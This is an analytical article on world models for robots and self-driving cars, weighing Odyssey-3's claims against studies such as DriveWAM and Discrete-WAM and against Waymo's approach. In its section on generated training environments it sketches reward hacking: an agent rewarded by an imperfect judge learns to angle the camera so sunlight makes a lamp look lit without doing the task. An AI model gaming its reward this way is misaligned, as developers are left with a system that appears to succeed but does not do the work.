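The true flow-matching velocities are *v*ᶻ for video and *v*ᵃ for actions, and the hats mark the network's estimates. The weight *β* sets how much actions count relative to video, and Shi and colleagues set it to 1. They adjusted the entire video model instead of freezing it.

The team trained on 100,000 20-second clips and tested on another 1,000. Over four seconds, the predicted path was on average 0.83 metres from the one the human drove. At the end of the four seconds, the gap was 2.47 metres. Nvidia's Alpamayo-1.5, which had trained on about 80,000 hours of driving, had an average error of 1.44 metres when restricted to the same front camera.

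These are open-loop results. The vision-language model also receives a route command, which the team derived from the path the driver went on to take. The command is only left, right or straight, similar to a navigation app's directions, but it removes some of the uncertainty at junctions.

Shi and colleagues also limited the growth of the key-value cache by keeping the entries most relevant to the current prediction and dropping repetitive ones, such as those for empty road. Over a 300-second run, this reduced the cache from 3.07 to 0.25 gigabytes. On the 20-second clips, the average error rose only to 0.89 metres. Dropping the oldest entries saved as much memory but raised the error to 1.40 metres.

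### Discrete-WAM

*Discrete-WAM* (2026), from the carmaker Xiaomi EV, turns both pictures and actions into discrete tokens, so one transformer can process them in a single sequence. Its action tokens form a grid of forward and sideways accelerations.

Xiaomi's team spreads each target over the neighbouring grid points, which avoids the rounding that a grid would normally impose on every movement. If the grid has points at 0 and 0.5 metres per second squared, a recorded acceleration of 0.2 gets a weight of 0.6 on the first and 0.4 on the second, so the weighted sum is exactly 0.2.

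The transformer trains on three tasks: predicting future images from given actions, predicting images and actions together, and choosing actions for a given scene. To choose actions, it first makes a broad decision, such as which lane to aim for, and then fills in the detailed accelerations. It drafts all the accelerations at once and revises them over several rounds, replacing only those for which it predicts a new value with high confidence.

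The team first trained the model for 200,000 steps on nuPlan, a large collection of recorded driving. They then fine-tuned it on NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores a planned four-second path for safety, progress and comfort while the other traffic follows a recording. Finally, they trained it with reinforcement learning.

Discrete-WAM scored 92.2 out of 100 on the first version of NAVSIM, compared with 90.1 for DriveWAM and 94.8 for human drivers. The two models' scores aren't directly comparable because Xiaomi's team used the benchmark's score as the reward in the final training stage. Discrete-WAM scored 90.4 on the second version. The final training stage contributed only 0.4 points. In a separate test after pretraining, adding the broad decision raised the score from 84.7 to 87.2.

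### Why 20 hours might be enough

Odyssey's driving policy in India learned from about 20 hours of data. If the car recorded its controls 50 times a second, those hours would contain 3.6 million action examples (20 × 3,600 × 50).

Most of the examples in 20 hours of driving, sampled 50 times a second, would be near-copies. At 36 kilometres an hour, a car moves only 20 centimetres between samples, and the correct steering hardly changes. If a new situation arises every ten seconds, 20 hours contain 7,200 situations, many of them ordinary stretches of road. An event that happens once every two hours appears only ten times. A network that started from raw pixels would have to learn from this data what a road looks like in rain, at dusk and behind a bus, as well as how to steer.

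A decoder on a pretrained base may have much less to learn. For a car moving slowly around a bend, a standard approximation gives the angle of the front wheels:

tan(steering angle) = wheelbase / radius of the bend

For a car with a wheelbase of 2.7 metres on a bend with a radius of 50 metres, the steering angle is about 3 degrees. If the base model's features already contain the radius, the decoder needs to learn little more than the car's wheelbase. It can learn this from a few bends and apply it to others that look quite different. Real driving depends on many more quantities, including the speed and distance of everything nearby, but a video model needs most of them to predict the next frame.

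Cameron writes that predicting the next state teaches a model about "state, dynamics, and interactions" without anyone specifying them. NVIDIA's *Beyond VLAs* claims that a model that has already learned about physical interaction needs far less data on a new robot.

Pai and colleagues tested part of the argument by giving their decoder features from real video of an expert completing the task, instead of the model's own predictions. The success rate was nearly perfect, even when the video model had never trained on that robot's footage. It was lower with predicted video, but training on robot footage raised it. At least on these tasks, then, turning a known future into actions is fairly easy, and the hard part is predicting the right future. Ordinary video helps with that only if it shows what the robot should do. A model trained on video of California traffic may reasonably predict that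 the car ahead will stay in its lane.

### Testing the argument

A fair test of video pretraining trains the same decoder on the same demonstrations with and without it. Popa's account of the launch includes no such comparison for Odyssey-3. Several open studies have run this test or one close to it.

DriveWAM is the most direct match for driving, and its average error rose from 0.83 to 1.10 metres without video pretraining. For robots, *SpatialVAM* reports a much larger effect on Meta-World, where success fell to 4.6 per cent without it. *Surgical WAM* (2026) compares the best results of two surgical-robot policies trained on the same labelled data. The policy with video pretraining reached 86 per cent success after 80,000 training steps, while the one without it reached 79 per cent after 160,000.

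Two further studies tested an extra stage of video training. *X-World* (2026) measured the stage's effect on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks. *OpenWAM* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) trained the general model Wan2.2 on more than 10,000 hours of video, mostly of robots, while converting it to causal prediction.

| Study | Video training tested | Measure | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
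| Shi and colleagues | General video | Average path error (lower is better) | 1.10 m | 0.83 m |
| *SpatialVAM* | General video | Success on Meta-World | 4.6% | about 87% |
| *Surgical WAM* | Video without actions | Best success rate | 79% | 86% |
| *X-World* | Extra adaptation stage | Success on LIBERO | 92.1% | 97.4% |
| Yu and colleagues | Extra robot-video stage | Success on LIBERO's long tasks | 68.4% | 97.8% |
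| *Discrete-WAM* | Driving recordings | NAVSIM v2 score | 89.8 | 90.0 |

All six results favour video training, but the size of the benefit varies widely. The *SpatialVAM* figure probably overstates the benefit. Without pretraining, that model couldn't fit its own training examples, so the test shows that a very large network is a poor choice for a small dataset. A smaller network designed for little data would be a stronger baseline, and a full test of Odyssey's claim should include one.

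*Discrete-WAM* shows almost no benefit from pretraining, and adjusting all the pretrained parameters gave 89.7, slightly worse than starting from scratch. The pretraining used driving recordings similar to those in the benchmark, so it added little new information. The result suggests that pretraining matters less when labelled data is plentiful, but it isn't evidence against learning from general video.

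Shi and colleagues also trained a video-pretrained version of DriveWAM on only 4,000 driving clips, or about 22 hours, which is roughly Odyssey's scale. Its average error was 1.01 metres. The version without video pretraining had an average error of 1.10 metres, even though it was trained on 100,000 clips, or about 556 hours. On this test, video pretraining reduced error more than a 25-fold increase in driving data did. This is the best open evidence that 20 hours could be enough for a competent policy.

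The driving result has two limits. The 4,000 clips came from a collection of about 1,700 hours that the team had filtered to remove simple scenes, so they contain far more variety than 20 hours of continuous driving would. And an average error of one metre over four seconds doesn't show whether the car would stay on the road in a closed-loop test.

Whether pretraining helps can also depend on how engineers adapt the base. When Shi and colleagues kept the pretrained parameters but trained only on actions, the error was 1.23 metres, worse than with no pretraining. They suggest that this training destroyed what the model had learned from video. But *X-World* reports almost the same success rate without the video objective (98.3 per cent) as with it (98.5 per cent). Freezing the base avoids the danger, so it matters that Odyssey does not say whether it did this.

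### From a few examples to none

Cameron wants Odyssey-3 to adapt to unfamiliar hardware from one example, and eventually from none. One demonstration can be enough for a new task. Pai and colleagues' system succeeded 77 per cent of the time with a single recorded episode per task, although its decoder learned from several tasks on the same robot and its video model had also trained on robot footage. Adapting to a new machine is harder because its controls are unfamiliar. Jin's survey of the field, *World Models and World Action Models (WAM)*, lists generalising across embodiments among the open challenges.

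Suppose an engineer connects the model to an arm it has never controlled. A command of 0.3 to the fourth joint might mean an angle, a speed or a force, and a positive number might turn the joint either way. Video of other robots doesn't show which is right. One demonstration helps only with the joints that move in it, so a recording in which the operator never rotates the wrist doesn't show what the wrist command does.

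The arm could find out by making small movements and watching the results through its camera. Yu and colleagues' work suggests that such data is valuable. They trained an inverse dynamics model in simulation, froze it, and used it on four new tasks, adapting only the video model. The robot succeeded 21.5 per cent of the time when the inverse model had learned from demonstrations alone, and 84.0 per cent when it had also learned from other movements made from the same starting positions. Nobody has to demonstrate those extra movements, so Cameron's goal of no demonstrations looks more realistic than a goal of no data. Such experimenting is easy for an arm on a bench, but dangerous for a car in traffic or a drone near a wall.

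Force is harder to learn from video. A gripper holding an egg looks much the same whether it is squeezing gently or about to break the shell. Video shows the result of too much force but rarely the amount. *VeriTouch* (2026) addresses this with a world model that generates touch signals as well as pictures. Training such a model requires recordings from touch sensors, which are scarcer online than video.

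## Results on robot arms, humanoids, drones and video games

Odyssey has demonstrated Odyssey-3 in six areas: robot arms, humanoids, a car, drones, a video game and generated environments for training AI agents. Popa's launch report lists all six, and Cameron has since described a demonstration in which two robot arms switch on a lamp. The table leaves out the car and the generated environments.

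| Machine | Data for that machine | What it did | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arms | Tens of hours of demonstrations | Poured cereal, wiped a plate, recovered from missed grasps | Not given |
| Two arms with a lamp | Not given | Plugged in a lamp and switched it on | Not given |
| Flexion's humanoid | Tens of hours of remote operation | Kept working when the lighting changed | Unnamed baselines |
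| Drones | Not given | Flew indoors | Not given |
| Video games | About two hours of *Grand Theft Auto V* | Played that game, then rode in two others | Not given |

None of these results comes with a success rate or a number of attempts, so it's impossible to tell how reliable the policies are.

### Robot arms

Pouring cereal and wiping a plate are awkward for a robot. Cereal sticks in the box and then comes out in a rush, so the robot has to track the flow and adjust the tilt. To clean a plate, the arm must press firmly without pushing the plate off the table, and a camera reveals little about how hard it is pressing.

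The policy learned from tens of hours of demonstrations. Popa's figure could be the total for all the tasks or the amount for each one. If an average demonstration lasts 30 seconds, 30 hours contain 3,600 demonstrations, or 360 per task if the figure is a total for ten tasks. Neither number is especially small by the standards of recent research, since Pai and colleagues' system often succeeded with only one recorded episode per task.

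More interestingly, the arms reportedly recovered from errors that weren't in the demonstrations, such as a missed grasp. Imitation often fails at such moments. A policy that has learned to grasp the box, lift it and pour into the bowl as a fixed sequence will continue through the remaining steps with an empty gripper after a miss.

Recovering from mistakes also makes long tasks practical. If an arm succeeds at each step of a six-step task 90 per cent of the time, it will complete the whole task 53 per cent of the time (0.9⁶). If it can also notice a failed step and retry it once with the same chance of success, it will complete each step 99 per cent of the time and the whole task 94 per cent of the time.

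Odyssey-3's knowledge of physics could explain the recovery. A model that predicts video well should predict that a held box will rise with the gripper, so its internal features may encode that the box has stayed on the table. A simpler explanation is that the scene just after a miss looks much as it did before the grasp, with the box upright and the gripper beside it. The demonstrations contain many such moments, each followed by a reach for the box, so any policy that responds mainly to the current image will tend to reach again, with or without a world model.

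Knocking the box on its side would be a better test, because the arm would have to pick it up from a position nobody had demonstrated. Engineers could then run the same test on a policy trained without the base model.

The demonstrations may also have contained missed grasps, since people who steer robot arms remotely sometimes miss. If operators missed and tried again in 1 per cent of 3,600 recordings, the policy would have had 36 examples of recovery to copy. Engineers often discard clumsy recordings, and Odyssey may have done so, but Popa's report doesn't describe any check for missed grasps.

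Odyssey also plans to test the arms with Poke & Wiggle. The value of these tests will depend on who chooses the objects and whether the results include failed attempts.

### The lamp

In the lamp demonstration at Odyssey, two robot arms were told to turn on a lamp. According to 송's account of Cameron's interview, the model inferred that it first had to plug the lamp in. One gripper couldn't line the plug up with the socket, so it passed the plug to the other arm to reorient it, and the arms then finished the task. Cameron said that this behaviour emerged from training and that nobody had explicitly instructed the model to do it.

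The task is more impressive than pouring cereal because the instruction leaves out a necessary step. The hand-over is also useful because a gripper often can't turn an object without letting go of it.

How surprising the behaviour is depends on the training data, which Song's report doesn't describe. The plug may not have been in the instruction, but operators may have demonstrated plugging things in. Recordings of two-arm work may well include passing an object from one gripper to the other, since this is a common way to turn it. If the demonstrations contained both skills, the model's achievement was combining them at the right time. If they contained neither, it must have learned from ordinary video that lamps need power and then found a way to act on that knowledge, which would be a much stronger result.

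Engineers could start with the lamp already plugged in, which could help show whether a model understands the task or has memorised a sequence. A model that understood the purpose of the plug would go straight to the switch, while one that had memorised the sequence might reach for the plug anyway. Engineers could also plug the lamp into an unplugged extension lead.

Cameron's own description of world models makes the lamp result harder to interpret. In the same interview, he compared a world model to muscle memory, like that of a driver whose hands move without conscious thought, and a language model to deliberate reasoning. Realising that a lamp needs plugging in looks more like reasoning than muscle memory. Cameron noted that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has argued that the two need to work together. Cameron also predicted that an equivalent of reasoning for world models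 would arrive within six months.

The two may be less distinct than the comparison suggests. A model trained on many videos of people setting up lamps could predict, without reasoning about electricity, that a hand will go to the plug. Alternatively, a language model may have broken the instruction into steps, though 송's report doesn't mention one. DriveWAM uses a vision-language model in a similar way, to describe the road ahead.

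### How many attempts are enough

Suppose a robot pours cereal ten times and succeeds every time. If its true success rate is *p*, and one attempt doesn't affect the next, the chance of this happening is *p*¹⁰. At 95 per cent confidence, the lowest success rate compatible with the result is the one that would produce ten successes only 5 per cent of the time:

*p*¹⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.74

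A perfect score in ten attempts is therefore compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74 per cent, at which the robot would spill roughly one bowl in four. With nine successes in ten, the lower limit falls to 61 per cent.

By the same calculation, a single success rules out only success rates below 5 per cent. To show that a robot succeeds at least 95 per cent of the time, engineers need 59 successes in a row, and for 99 per cent they need 299. If each attempt took two minutes, including resetting the objects, 59 attempts would take about two hours and 299 about ten. Both are less than the time Odyssey's operators spent recording demonstrations.

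These limits assume that the engineers report every attempt, but a video may show only the best one. The lamp demonstration, for example, may have worked on the first attempt or the twentieth. If a policy works 30 per cent of the time and the team films five attempts, the chance of at least one success is 83 per cent (1 − 0.7⁵).

The attempts also need to vary in the same ways as the robot's future work. Fifty-nine successes with the same box and bowl in the same positions would be weak evidence that the robot could do the task in a different kitchen.

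Comparing policies takes even more attempts. One policy might succeed in 8 of 10 attempts and another in 5 of 10. If the two were equally good and the 13 successes were spread at random over the 20 attempts, one would finish at least three successes ahead of the other about 35 per cent of the time. With 80 successes in 100 attempts against 50 in 100, a gap that large would be extremely unlikely to arise by chance.

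Other developers of world-action models, which predict both video and actions, have published more that outsiders can check. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Action* (2026) presents a 7-billion-parameter model that set a record success rate on RoboLab-120, a public leaderboard hosted by Nvidia. The company also released the model's weights and code, so anyone with suitable hardware can repeat the test. Leaderboard scores let readers compare models on the same tasks, though they don't show how a particular robot will perform in a particular kitchen.

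*Flex-π* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of two-arm robots, offers a closer comparison with the lamp. It tested a 6-billion-parameter model on real tasks, some of which required movements accurate to less than a millimetre. In one task, the robot repaired its own gripper. The model predicts a scene's three-dimensional shape and the identity of its objects as well as its appearance. The researchers report that it did up to two to six times as well as the strongest baselines, in both familiar and new conditions.

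A sixfold improvement could be from 10 to 60 per cent or only from 1 to 6 per cent, and "up to" means that the gain was smaller on some tasks. Even so, Yan and colleagues compared their model with other policies on the same kind of work and released their code. A similar comparison for the lamp task would show how much Odyssey-3 adds.

### Flexion's humanoids

The humanoid results may be the most useful evidence because they involve a second company, Flexion. It trained its policies on tens of hours of teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot remotely. Odyssey says the policies kept working under lighting changes that caused the tested baselines to fail.

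Flexion already had a capable system before Odyssey-3 came out. eWeek's *Flexion Reflect v1.0 Shows Why Humanoid Robot Software Matters* (2026) describes a video from 29 June in which a modified Unitree humanoid was given one spoken or written instruction. It fetched a parcel of snacks, using stairs and a lift, then unpacked it and put the contents in a drawer. Flexion argues that humanoids will be useful at work only if they can plan, recover from errors and complete longer sequences of tasks.

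Odyssey's launch photograph shows a Flexion humanoid, running on the new model, unpacking a crate. A Flexion robot had already unpacked a box more than three months earlier, so the photograph alone doesn't show what Odyssey-3 added. The lighting test could show that if its baselines were suitable.

Popa's report doesn't name the baselines, which matters a lot for interpreting their failure. If they were small networks trained from scratch on Flexion's recordings, it would be unsurprising that they failed. If a white cup has a brightness of 200 in the camera image and the table has 100, halving the light reduces these values to 100 and 50, so the cup is now as bright as the table was. A network that has learned to find the cup by its absolute brightness will reach for the wrong place, while one that compares neighbouring areas will still find it, because the cup is still twice as bright as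 the table.

A base model trained on a wide range of video learns from footage of objects in sunshine, shade and lamplight, and has to distinguish moving shadows from moving objects to predict what comes next. Its features would therefore plausibly change less with the lighting than those of a network trained in one room.

However, a vision-language-action model starts from a model trained on images and text, so its training also covers many kinds of lighting. If the baselines were good models of this type, trained on the same recordings, their failure would suggest that learning from video has an advantage over learning from still pictures. A comparison with Flexion's own earlier software would also show whether an existing user gains from switching.

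Engineers can also easily address lighting problems by randomly brightening, darkening and tinting the training images while leaving the recorded actions unchanged. A fair comparison would do this for every policy. Otherwise, one policy might do better only because it had seen more varied light in training.

Changes in lighting test only part of what Odyssey claims for its model. They affect how a scene looks but not how objects move, so they reveal little about physical prediction. A heavier crate or a slippery floor would test that better, although the camera might not show either in advance.

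The size of the effect also matters. Suppose Odyssey-3's policy succeeds 70 per cent of the time in any light, while a baseline succeeds 90 per cent of the time in normal light and 40 per cent in changed light. Odyssey-3's policy is more robust, but the baseline would work better in a warehouse with constant normal lighting. Odyssey would need to publish both policies' success rates in each condition to show which suits a given site.

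A humanoid must also keep its balance while it works. Developers often use a separate controller for this, which adjusts the legs and trunk many times a second while a slower policy decides where the hands should go. If Flexion does this, Odyssey-3 provides the vision and hand movements, and controlling the humanoid is closer to controlling two robot arms than it first appears.

Odyssey says that since the launch it has licensed the model to more than ten major companies in physical AI, the part of the industry that builds robots and self-driving vehicles. 송's report, published two months after the launch, doesn't name the companies or give any of their results. The licences show commercial interest, but a company may take one to find out whether the model works. Results from these companies would be valuable because they have their own robots and can choose their own tests. Flexion's account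 of the lighting test would also help, since the existing one comes from Odyssey.

### Drones

The published drone result is little more than a statement that Odyssey-3 guided drones indoors. Popa's report doesn't give the hours of training data, the number of flights or a description of the route. It also leaves out how often the drones hit something and whether they had flown in the same rooms during training.

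Indoor flight can be trivial in an empty hall, where a drone only has to keep straight, and very hard in a furnished flat. There it has to pass through doorways and avoid moving people and thin objects such as cables, usually without a satellite signal to give its position. At 2 metres a second, with 20 commands a second, the drone travels 10 centimetres between commands, so a doorway with 15 centimetres of clearance on each side leaves little time to correct a mistake.

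It is also unclear how much of the flying the model does. Ordinary drones have a flight controller that keeps them level by adjusting the motors hundreds of times a second. A policy can send that controller a simple command, such as "move forward at 1 metre a second", without having learned how to stay in the air. If Odyssey-3 relies on such a controller, which would be a sensible design, its task would be more like steering a slow vehicle than balancing an unstable machine.

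The drone result suggests at most that Odyssey's method extends to a camera that moves freely in three dimensions. Even a short report of the number of collisions and distance flown in unfamiliar rooms would let readers compare Odyssey-3 with existing drone software.

### Video games

Odyssey trained a policy on about two hours of *Grand Theft Auto V*, a game set in a modern city in which players can drive, walk and shoot. Without further training, it then used the policy for horse riding in *Red Dead Redemption 2*, a western, and motorcycle riding in *Sleeping Dogs*, which is set in Hong Kong.

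Two hours is only about a tenth of the data Odyssey used for driving in India. A policy that learned from raw pixels might easily tie its steering to the look of the streets in *Grand Theft Auto V* and fail on a dirt track. The transfer suggests that the decoder relies on more general information that a pretrained base should supply, such as where the open path lies and how fast the scene is moving.

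But the games are similar in the ways that matter most to a decoder. All three usually show the rider or vehicle from behind, with the path ahead in the upper part of the screen. Their default keyboard keys for moving forward and steering are also the same. The decoder could therefore produce the same outputs for a horse as for a car. The speed and turning circle differ, but a policy that receives a new frame many times a second can correct for much of that.

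The result is therefore evidence of transfer between appearances, with some change in how the vehicle moves. It provides little evidence about transfer between embodiments with different controls, which is what Cameron wants for unfamiliar robots. Engineers could test that by swapping the steering keys. A policy trained only on the original keys would steer the wrong way at first, and would need at least a few seconds of experience to detect the change. Switching to a first-person view would test how much the policy depends on seeing the vehicle from behind.

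"Without further training" describes only the policy, and the base model may already have seen the other two games. Internet video includes a vast amount of recorded gameplay, and all three games are popular. If Odyssey's training data included hours of horse riding from *Red Dead Redemption 2*, the base model had already learned what that game looks like and how its horses move. A game released after the base model finished training would be a cleaner test.

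The task also needs a definition. A player might keep a motorcycle moving for some time by holding down the forward key and turning away from walls, but completing a mission requires following instructions, choosing a route and remembering a goal for several minutes. Odyssey could report the average distance before a crash or the share of missions completed, and compare the result with that of a simple program that only follows the road.

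Games are also the easiest place to collect such figures, so a missing number is harder to excuse here than with a humanoid. A crash does no damage, the game can restart from the same point, and several copies can run at once. After 1,000 rides with a 90 per cent success rate, the uncertainty would be only about 2 percentage points either way.

A model that plays *Grand Theft Auto V* well may not drive a real car well, since players routinely run red lights and drive on the pavement. Cameron raised this problem in an interview for Masters of Scale's *World Models*, saying that driving data can come from dashcams or games, but that he doesn't want the model to learn from people driving in *Grand Theft Auto*. Separate decoders help, because the car's decoder never has to copy a player's steering. But if the shared base has learned from the same footage to expect reckless driving, Odyssey would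 also have to make sure that the base can distinguish a game from a real street.

According to the same interview, companies now pay people to play games. Recordings made this way can include every key press, so engineers could also use them to train a decoder.

### Generated environments for training agents

Odyssey-3 can also simulate the environment in which another agent learns. In that case, a program gives the model the inputs that a person would give in the preview.

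Odyssey had already built much of the necessary interface for an earlier model. In January 2026, developers using Odyssey-2 Pro could submit a prompt with actions at exact times and get back a finished video, Cameron wrote. They could also open a live stream and have a program act on it at any moment. An agent that learns by trial and error needs the live stream, because it chooses each action after seeing the result of the previous one.

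A training session for such an agent runs as follows:

1. The world model generates a starting scene, such as a kitchen with an unlit lamp.
2. The agent looks at the picture and chooses an action.
3. The world model generates what happens next.
4. A separate program decides whether the agent deserves a reward.
5. The steps from the agent's choice onward repeat until the attempt ends. Training then makes the rewarded actions more likely.

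The reward is easy to calculate in an ordinary game or simulator because the program stores facts such as whether a lamp is on. A generated environment consists of pictures and the model's internal numbers, with no separate record of the lamp's state, so developers need a person or another AI model to judge the pictures.

A small error rate in that judge can cause serious problems early in training. Suppose the agent succeeds in 20 of its first 1,000 attempts, and the judge wrongly accepts 5 per cent of the failures. The agent will then be rewarded for 49 failures and 20 successes, so about 71 per cent of its rewards will be for failures. If one of the rewarded failures is easy to repeat, such as turning the camera until sunlight from a window makes the lamp look lit, the agent may learn to do that instead of the task.

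Generated environments could still be very useful for providing variety. A developer can ask for a hundred different kitchens and then add a dropped glass or a child running past, whereas a conventional simulator needs someone to model the objects and program their behaviour. But nobody can inspect a generated kitchen's rules in advance, so developers have to find its faults by using it.

Popa's report includes these environments among the six areas but gives no results for any agent trained in them. The most useful experiment would be to train one agent in Odyssey's worlds and another in a conventional simulator, using the same amount of compute for each, and test both on a real machine.

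## Driving in India after training in generated video

Conventional self-driving software divides the work among several models. A perception model turns sensor readings into a list of objects, such as a cyclist 15 metres ahead moving at 4 metres a second. A prediction model estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds, and a planning model chooses a path between them. Engineers add hand-written rules, such as how much room to leave a cyclist.

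Cameron spent eight years building driverless cars and now regards this design as a mistake. In 송's account of his December interview, he says the cars are robotic but not very intelligent, and sometimes stop in absurd situations. He argues that more driving data doesn't fix this, because a car trained on hundreds of thousands of hours can still fail when something new happens.

Dividing the work can also lose information. If the perception model's list has no entry for where people are looking, the prediction model can't take into account that the cyclist has just glanced over her shoulder, as people often do before turning. An end-to-end system avoids this problem by using one network to turn sensor data into driving commands. Wayve has built its cars this way for years. Fortune (2025) contrasts Wayve's approach with the separate, rule-based modules that Tesla preferred when Elon Musk first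 heard about the company. Tesla has since also moved to an end-to-end system.

Cameron still admires one of the old modules, the prediction model. He told Masters of Scale that these models felt like "magic" because they tended to be right about the next five seconds or so, and that Odyssey began as an attempt to do the same for the whole world. Odyssey's *Why We Must Build World Models* says self-driving companies such as Waymo largely solved next-state prediction on the road years ago. Cameron mainly objects that these models worked only on roads and needed rules and other models to turn their forecasts into driving.

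### Waymo's reply

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project in 2009, has the best evidence that careful engineering within a limited area works. Its cars had driven more than 200 million miles (about 320 million kilometres) without a human driver by August 2026, according to Waymo (2026). The company's own *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), published when the total was well over 100 million miles, reports that its cars had less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers.

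In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president for onboard software, argued against relying on a single network. He said Waymo had tried pure end-to-end systems and found they couldn't meet its safety standard at the scale it operates. He argued that even the best large models hallucinate, and that a car can't correct a mistake afterward as a chatbot can. Separate outputs make some mistakes easier to catch. Engineers can check whether the perception model detected a pedestrian, and a rule can reject a path that passes too close to one.

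Cameron's description fits Waymo's early cars better than its present ones. Waymo once used many specialised models, including one to find pedestrians and another to detect traffic light changes, but it has gradually replaced them with fewer, larger models. The two sides now agree that most of the system should learn from data, but disagree about how much structure and checking to keep around the learned parts.

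Waymo's other objection concerns sensors. Thirumalai said that its models could see far better with cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) together than with any of them removed. Ordinary video contains no lidar or radar readings, so a policy trained only in generated video learns to drive by camera unless engineers also train the world model to generate the other signals.

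The safety record is strong evidence for Waymo's system as a whole, but it doesn't show how much the division into modules contributes. The cars also benefit from better sensors than many rivals have, detailed maps and more than 15 years of testing. Waymo has a commercial interest in the argument too, because strict safety standards favour the company with the longest record, as Axios points out.

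The record also doesn't refute Cameron's complaint that such cars are narrow and expensive to extend. He concedes that they work where they operate, and called a Waymo ride 50 miles north from his house and back "amazing". A good result from a small amount of data in a new country would support his point about the cost of expansion, but it would be very weak evidence about serious crashes, which are too rare to measure in a short test.

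### The test on Indian roads

Odyssey added a driving policy to Odyssey-3 and ran it on real roads in India, with a safety driver ready to take over. Because the test was closed-loop, it was more demanding than the open-loop test of DriveWAM.

Popa reports that the policy learned from "about 20 hours of data", which could mean recorded driving or generated video. Accounts differ on which it was, and Odyssey tested policies trained on each.

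If the hours were recorded, one car could have collected them in three working days, which suggests that the method needs little real driving. Cameron had told Masters of Scale that 10 hours of demonstrations might be enough for a general world model, and compared this with human learners, who need less than 30 hours of driving.

If the 20 hours were generated, the figure is much less meaningful, because a simulator that can produce 20 hours can also produce 2,000. The harder task would be teaching the simulator what Indian traffic looks like from that car's camera and how the car responds to its controls, which may have required recordings. The useful measurement would then be how driving improves as the generated hours increase.

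Even on the more favourable reading, a small dataset doesn't by itself show that the world model was responsible for the result. Nvidia's Alpamayo 1 learned from 80,000 hours of driving, 4,000 times as much as the policy in India. Yet KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026), which presents an open driving policy, reports that its network beat Alpamayo 1 and that model's successor in AlpaSim, a closed-loop simulator. KE:SAI's network has 68 million parameters, about one two-hundredth as many as Odyssey-3, and trains in less than a day on eight chips. A good training method can evidently make up for a lot of scale, so a network like this would be a good baseline for the Indian roads.

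### What 77 per cent means

In Odyssey's central result, driving policies trained entirely in its simulator went about 77 per cent as far between interventions as policies trained on real footage. They therefore needed about 30 per cent more interventions per kilometre (1 / 0.77 ≈ 1.30).

The ratio measures the sim-to-real gap, the performance lost by training in generated video instead of on real driving. A gap of this size would be encouraging, because a policy that loses only a quarter of its range has clearly learned something that applies to real roads. If the generated traffic had been too unlike real traffic, the policy could easily have failed within a few metres.

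But the ratio doesn't show how well either kind of policy drives. It would be the same if they averaged 0.77 and 1 kilometre between interventions, or 770 and 1,000. At the shorter distances, the safety driver would take over several times on a trip across town, while at the longer ones the car might go for weeks without help.

The number of interventions also determines how far to trust the ratio. If interventions happen independently at a steady rate, an approximate 95 per cent range is:

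0.77 × exp(±1.96 × √(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂))

Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of interventions for the two kinds of policy. With 30 interventions for each, the square root is 0.258 and the exponential is 1.66 or its inverse. The range runs from 0.77 / 1.66, or about 0.46, to 0.77 × 1.66, or about 1.28. The simulator-trained policies need help more than twice as often as the others at the lower end, and less often than the others at the upper end.

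| Interventions for each kind of policy | 95% range around 0.77 |
|---|---|
| 30 | 0.46 to 1.28 |
| 113 | 0.59 to 1.00 |
| 300 | 0.66 to 0.90 |

A test would need about 113 interventions for each kind of policy to rule out that the two are equally good. If the policies trained on real footage went 5 kilometres between interventions, they would have to drive about 565 kilometres and the others about 435, or 1,000 in all. A company that has raised $310 million can afford that. Popa's report doesn't give the number of interventions, the distance or the route, so the ratio could be a reliable measurement or little better than a guess.

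The true range is probably wider than the one the formula gives, because interventions tend to cluster. If a policy fails every time at one confusing junction, and the route crosses that junction ten times, the ten interventions provide little more information than one.

Test conditions also matter. A policy will need more help at rush hour than another policy driving the same road at dawn. Safety drivers also differ in how long they wait before taking over, and one who knows that a policy was never trained on real footage may brake sooner. Odyssey could address both problems by switching randomly between policies on the same route without telling the driver which one is running.

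Interventions also vary in seriousness. A car that waits too long behind a parked lorry and a car that is about to hit a pedestrian each add one to the count. A policy trained in generated video might make more dangerous mistakes and fewer annoying ones, or the reverse, without changing the intervention ratio.

"Trained entirely in the simulator" can apply only to the driving policy, because the base model behind the simulator learned from a great deal of real video, quite possibly including Indian traffic. The result suggests that recordings can be used mainly to train the world model, so that engineers need fewer of them for each new policy, but not that a car can learn to drive without any real footage.

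### Why practise in a simulator

Recorded driving leaves out most of the situations in which a policy needs help. Suppose a human driver stays within 20 centimetres of the centre of the lane. A policy that copies her may drift 60 centimetres to one side, where the camera's view is unlike any in the recordings. The policy may then steer worse and drift further.

A simple calculation shows how costly this can be. Let the policy make ten decisions a second for 20 seconds, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a mistake at each decision while it is on familiar ground. If it could recover at once, it would make 0.2 mistakes on average (200 × 0.001). In the worst case, it never recovers, and every decision after the first mistake is wrong too. The average is then close to:

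0.001 × 200² / 2 = 20 mistakes

This approximation slightly overstates the total, but it shows why the damage grows roughly with the square of the journey's length.

A policy trained on recordings may also learn to repeat its own recent motion, if it can detect that motion, instead of responding to the road. For example, a car at a red light stands still for hundreds of consecutive frames, and in nearly all of them the driver's next action is to stay still. A policy that learns to stay still and ignore the light will score well on recordings, but it will remain stopped indefinitely after the light turns green. Researchers call this the copycat problem, and KE:SAI designed its training method partly to overcome it.

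In a simulator, the policy can make these mistakes and continue from the results, because the world model can generate the view from 60 centimetres off centre. Training then needs a way to supply the action the policy should have taken.

One method uses the original recording as a guide. If the human driver was in the centre of the lane two seconds later, engineers can calculate the steering that would bring the drifting car back to that point and train the policy to copy it. Another method is reinforcement learning, which rewards progress and penalises collisions without specifying how the policy should steer. The first method is more stable, but the second can teach responses that don't appear in the recordings. Popa doesn't say which one Odyssey used.

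comma.ai, a company that makes driver-assistance systems, has trained policies in two kinds of simulator. One takes a recorded picture, estimates the distance of everything in it, and shifts the pixels to show the scene from a slightly different position. The other is a learned world model. Both produced policies that learned to drive without hand-coded driving rules, and the company tested them in closed-loop simulation and on real roads.

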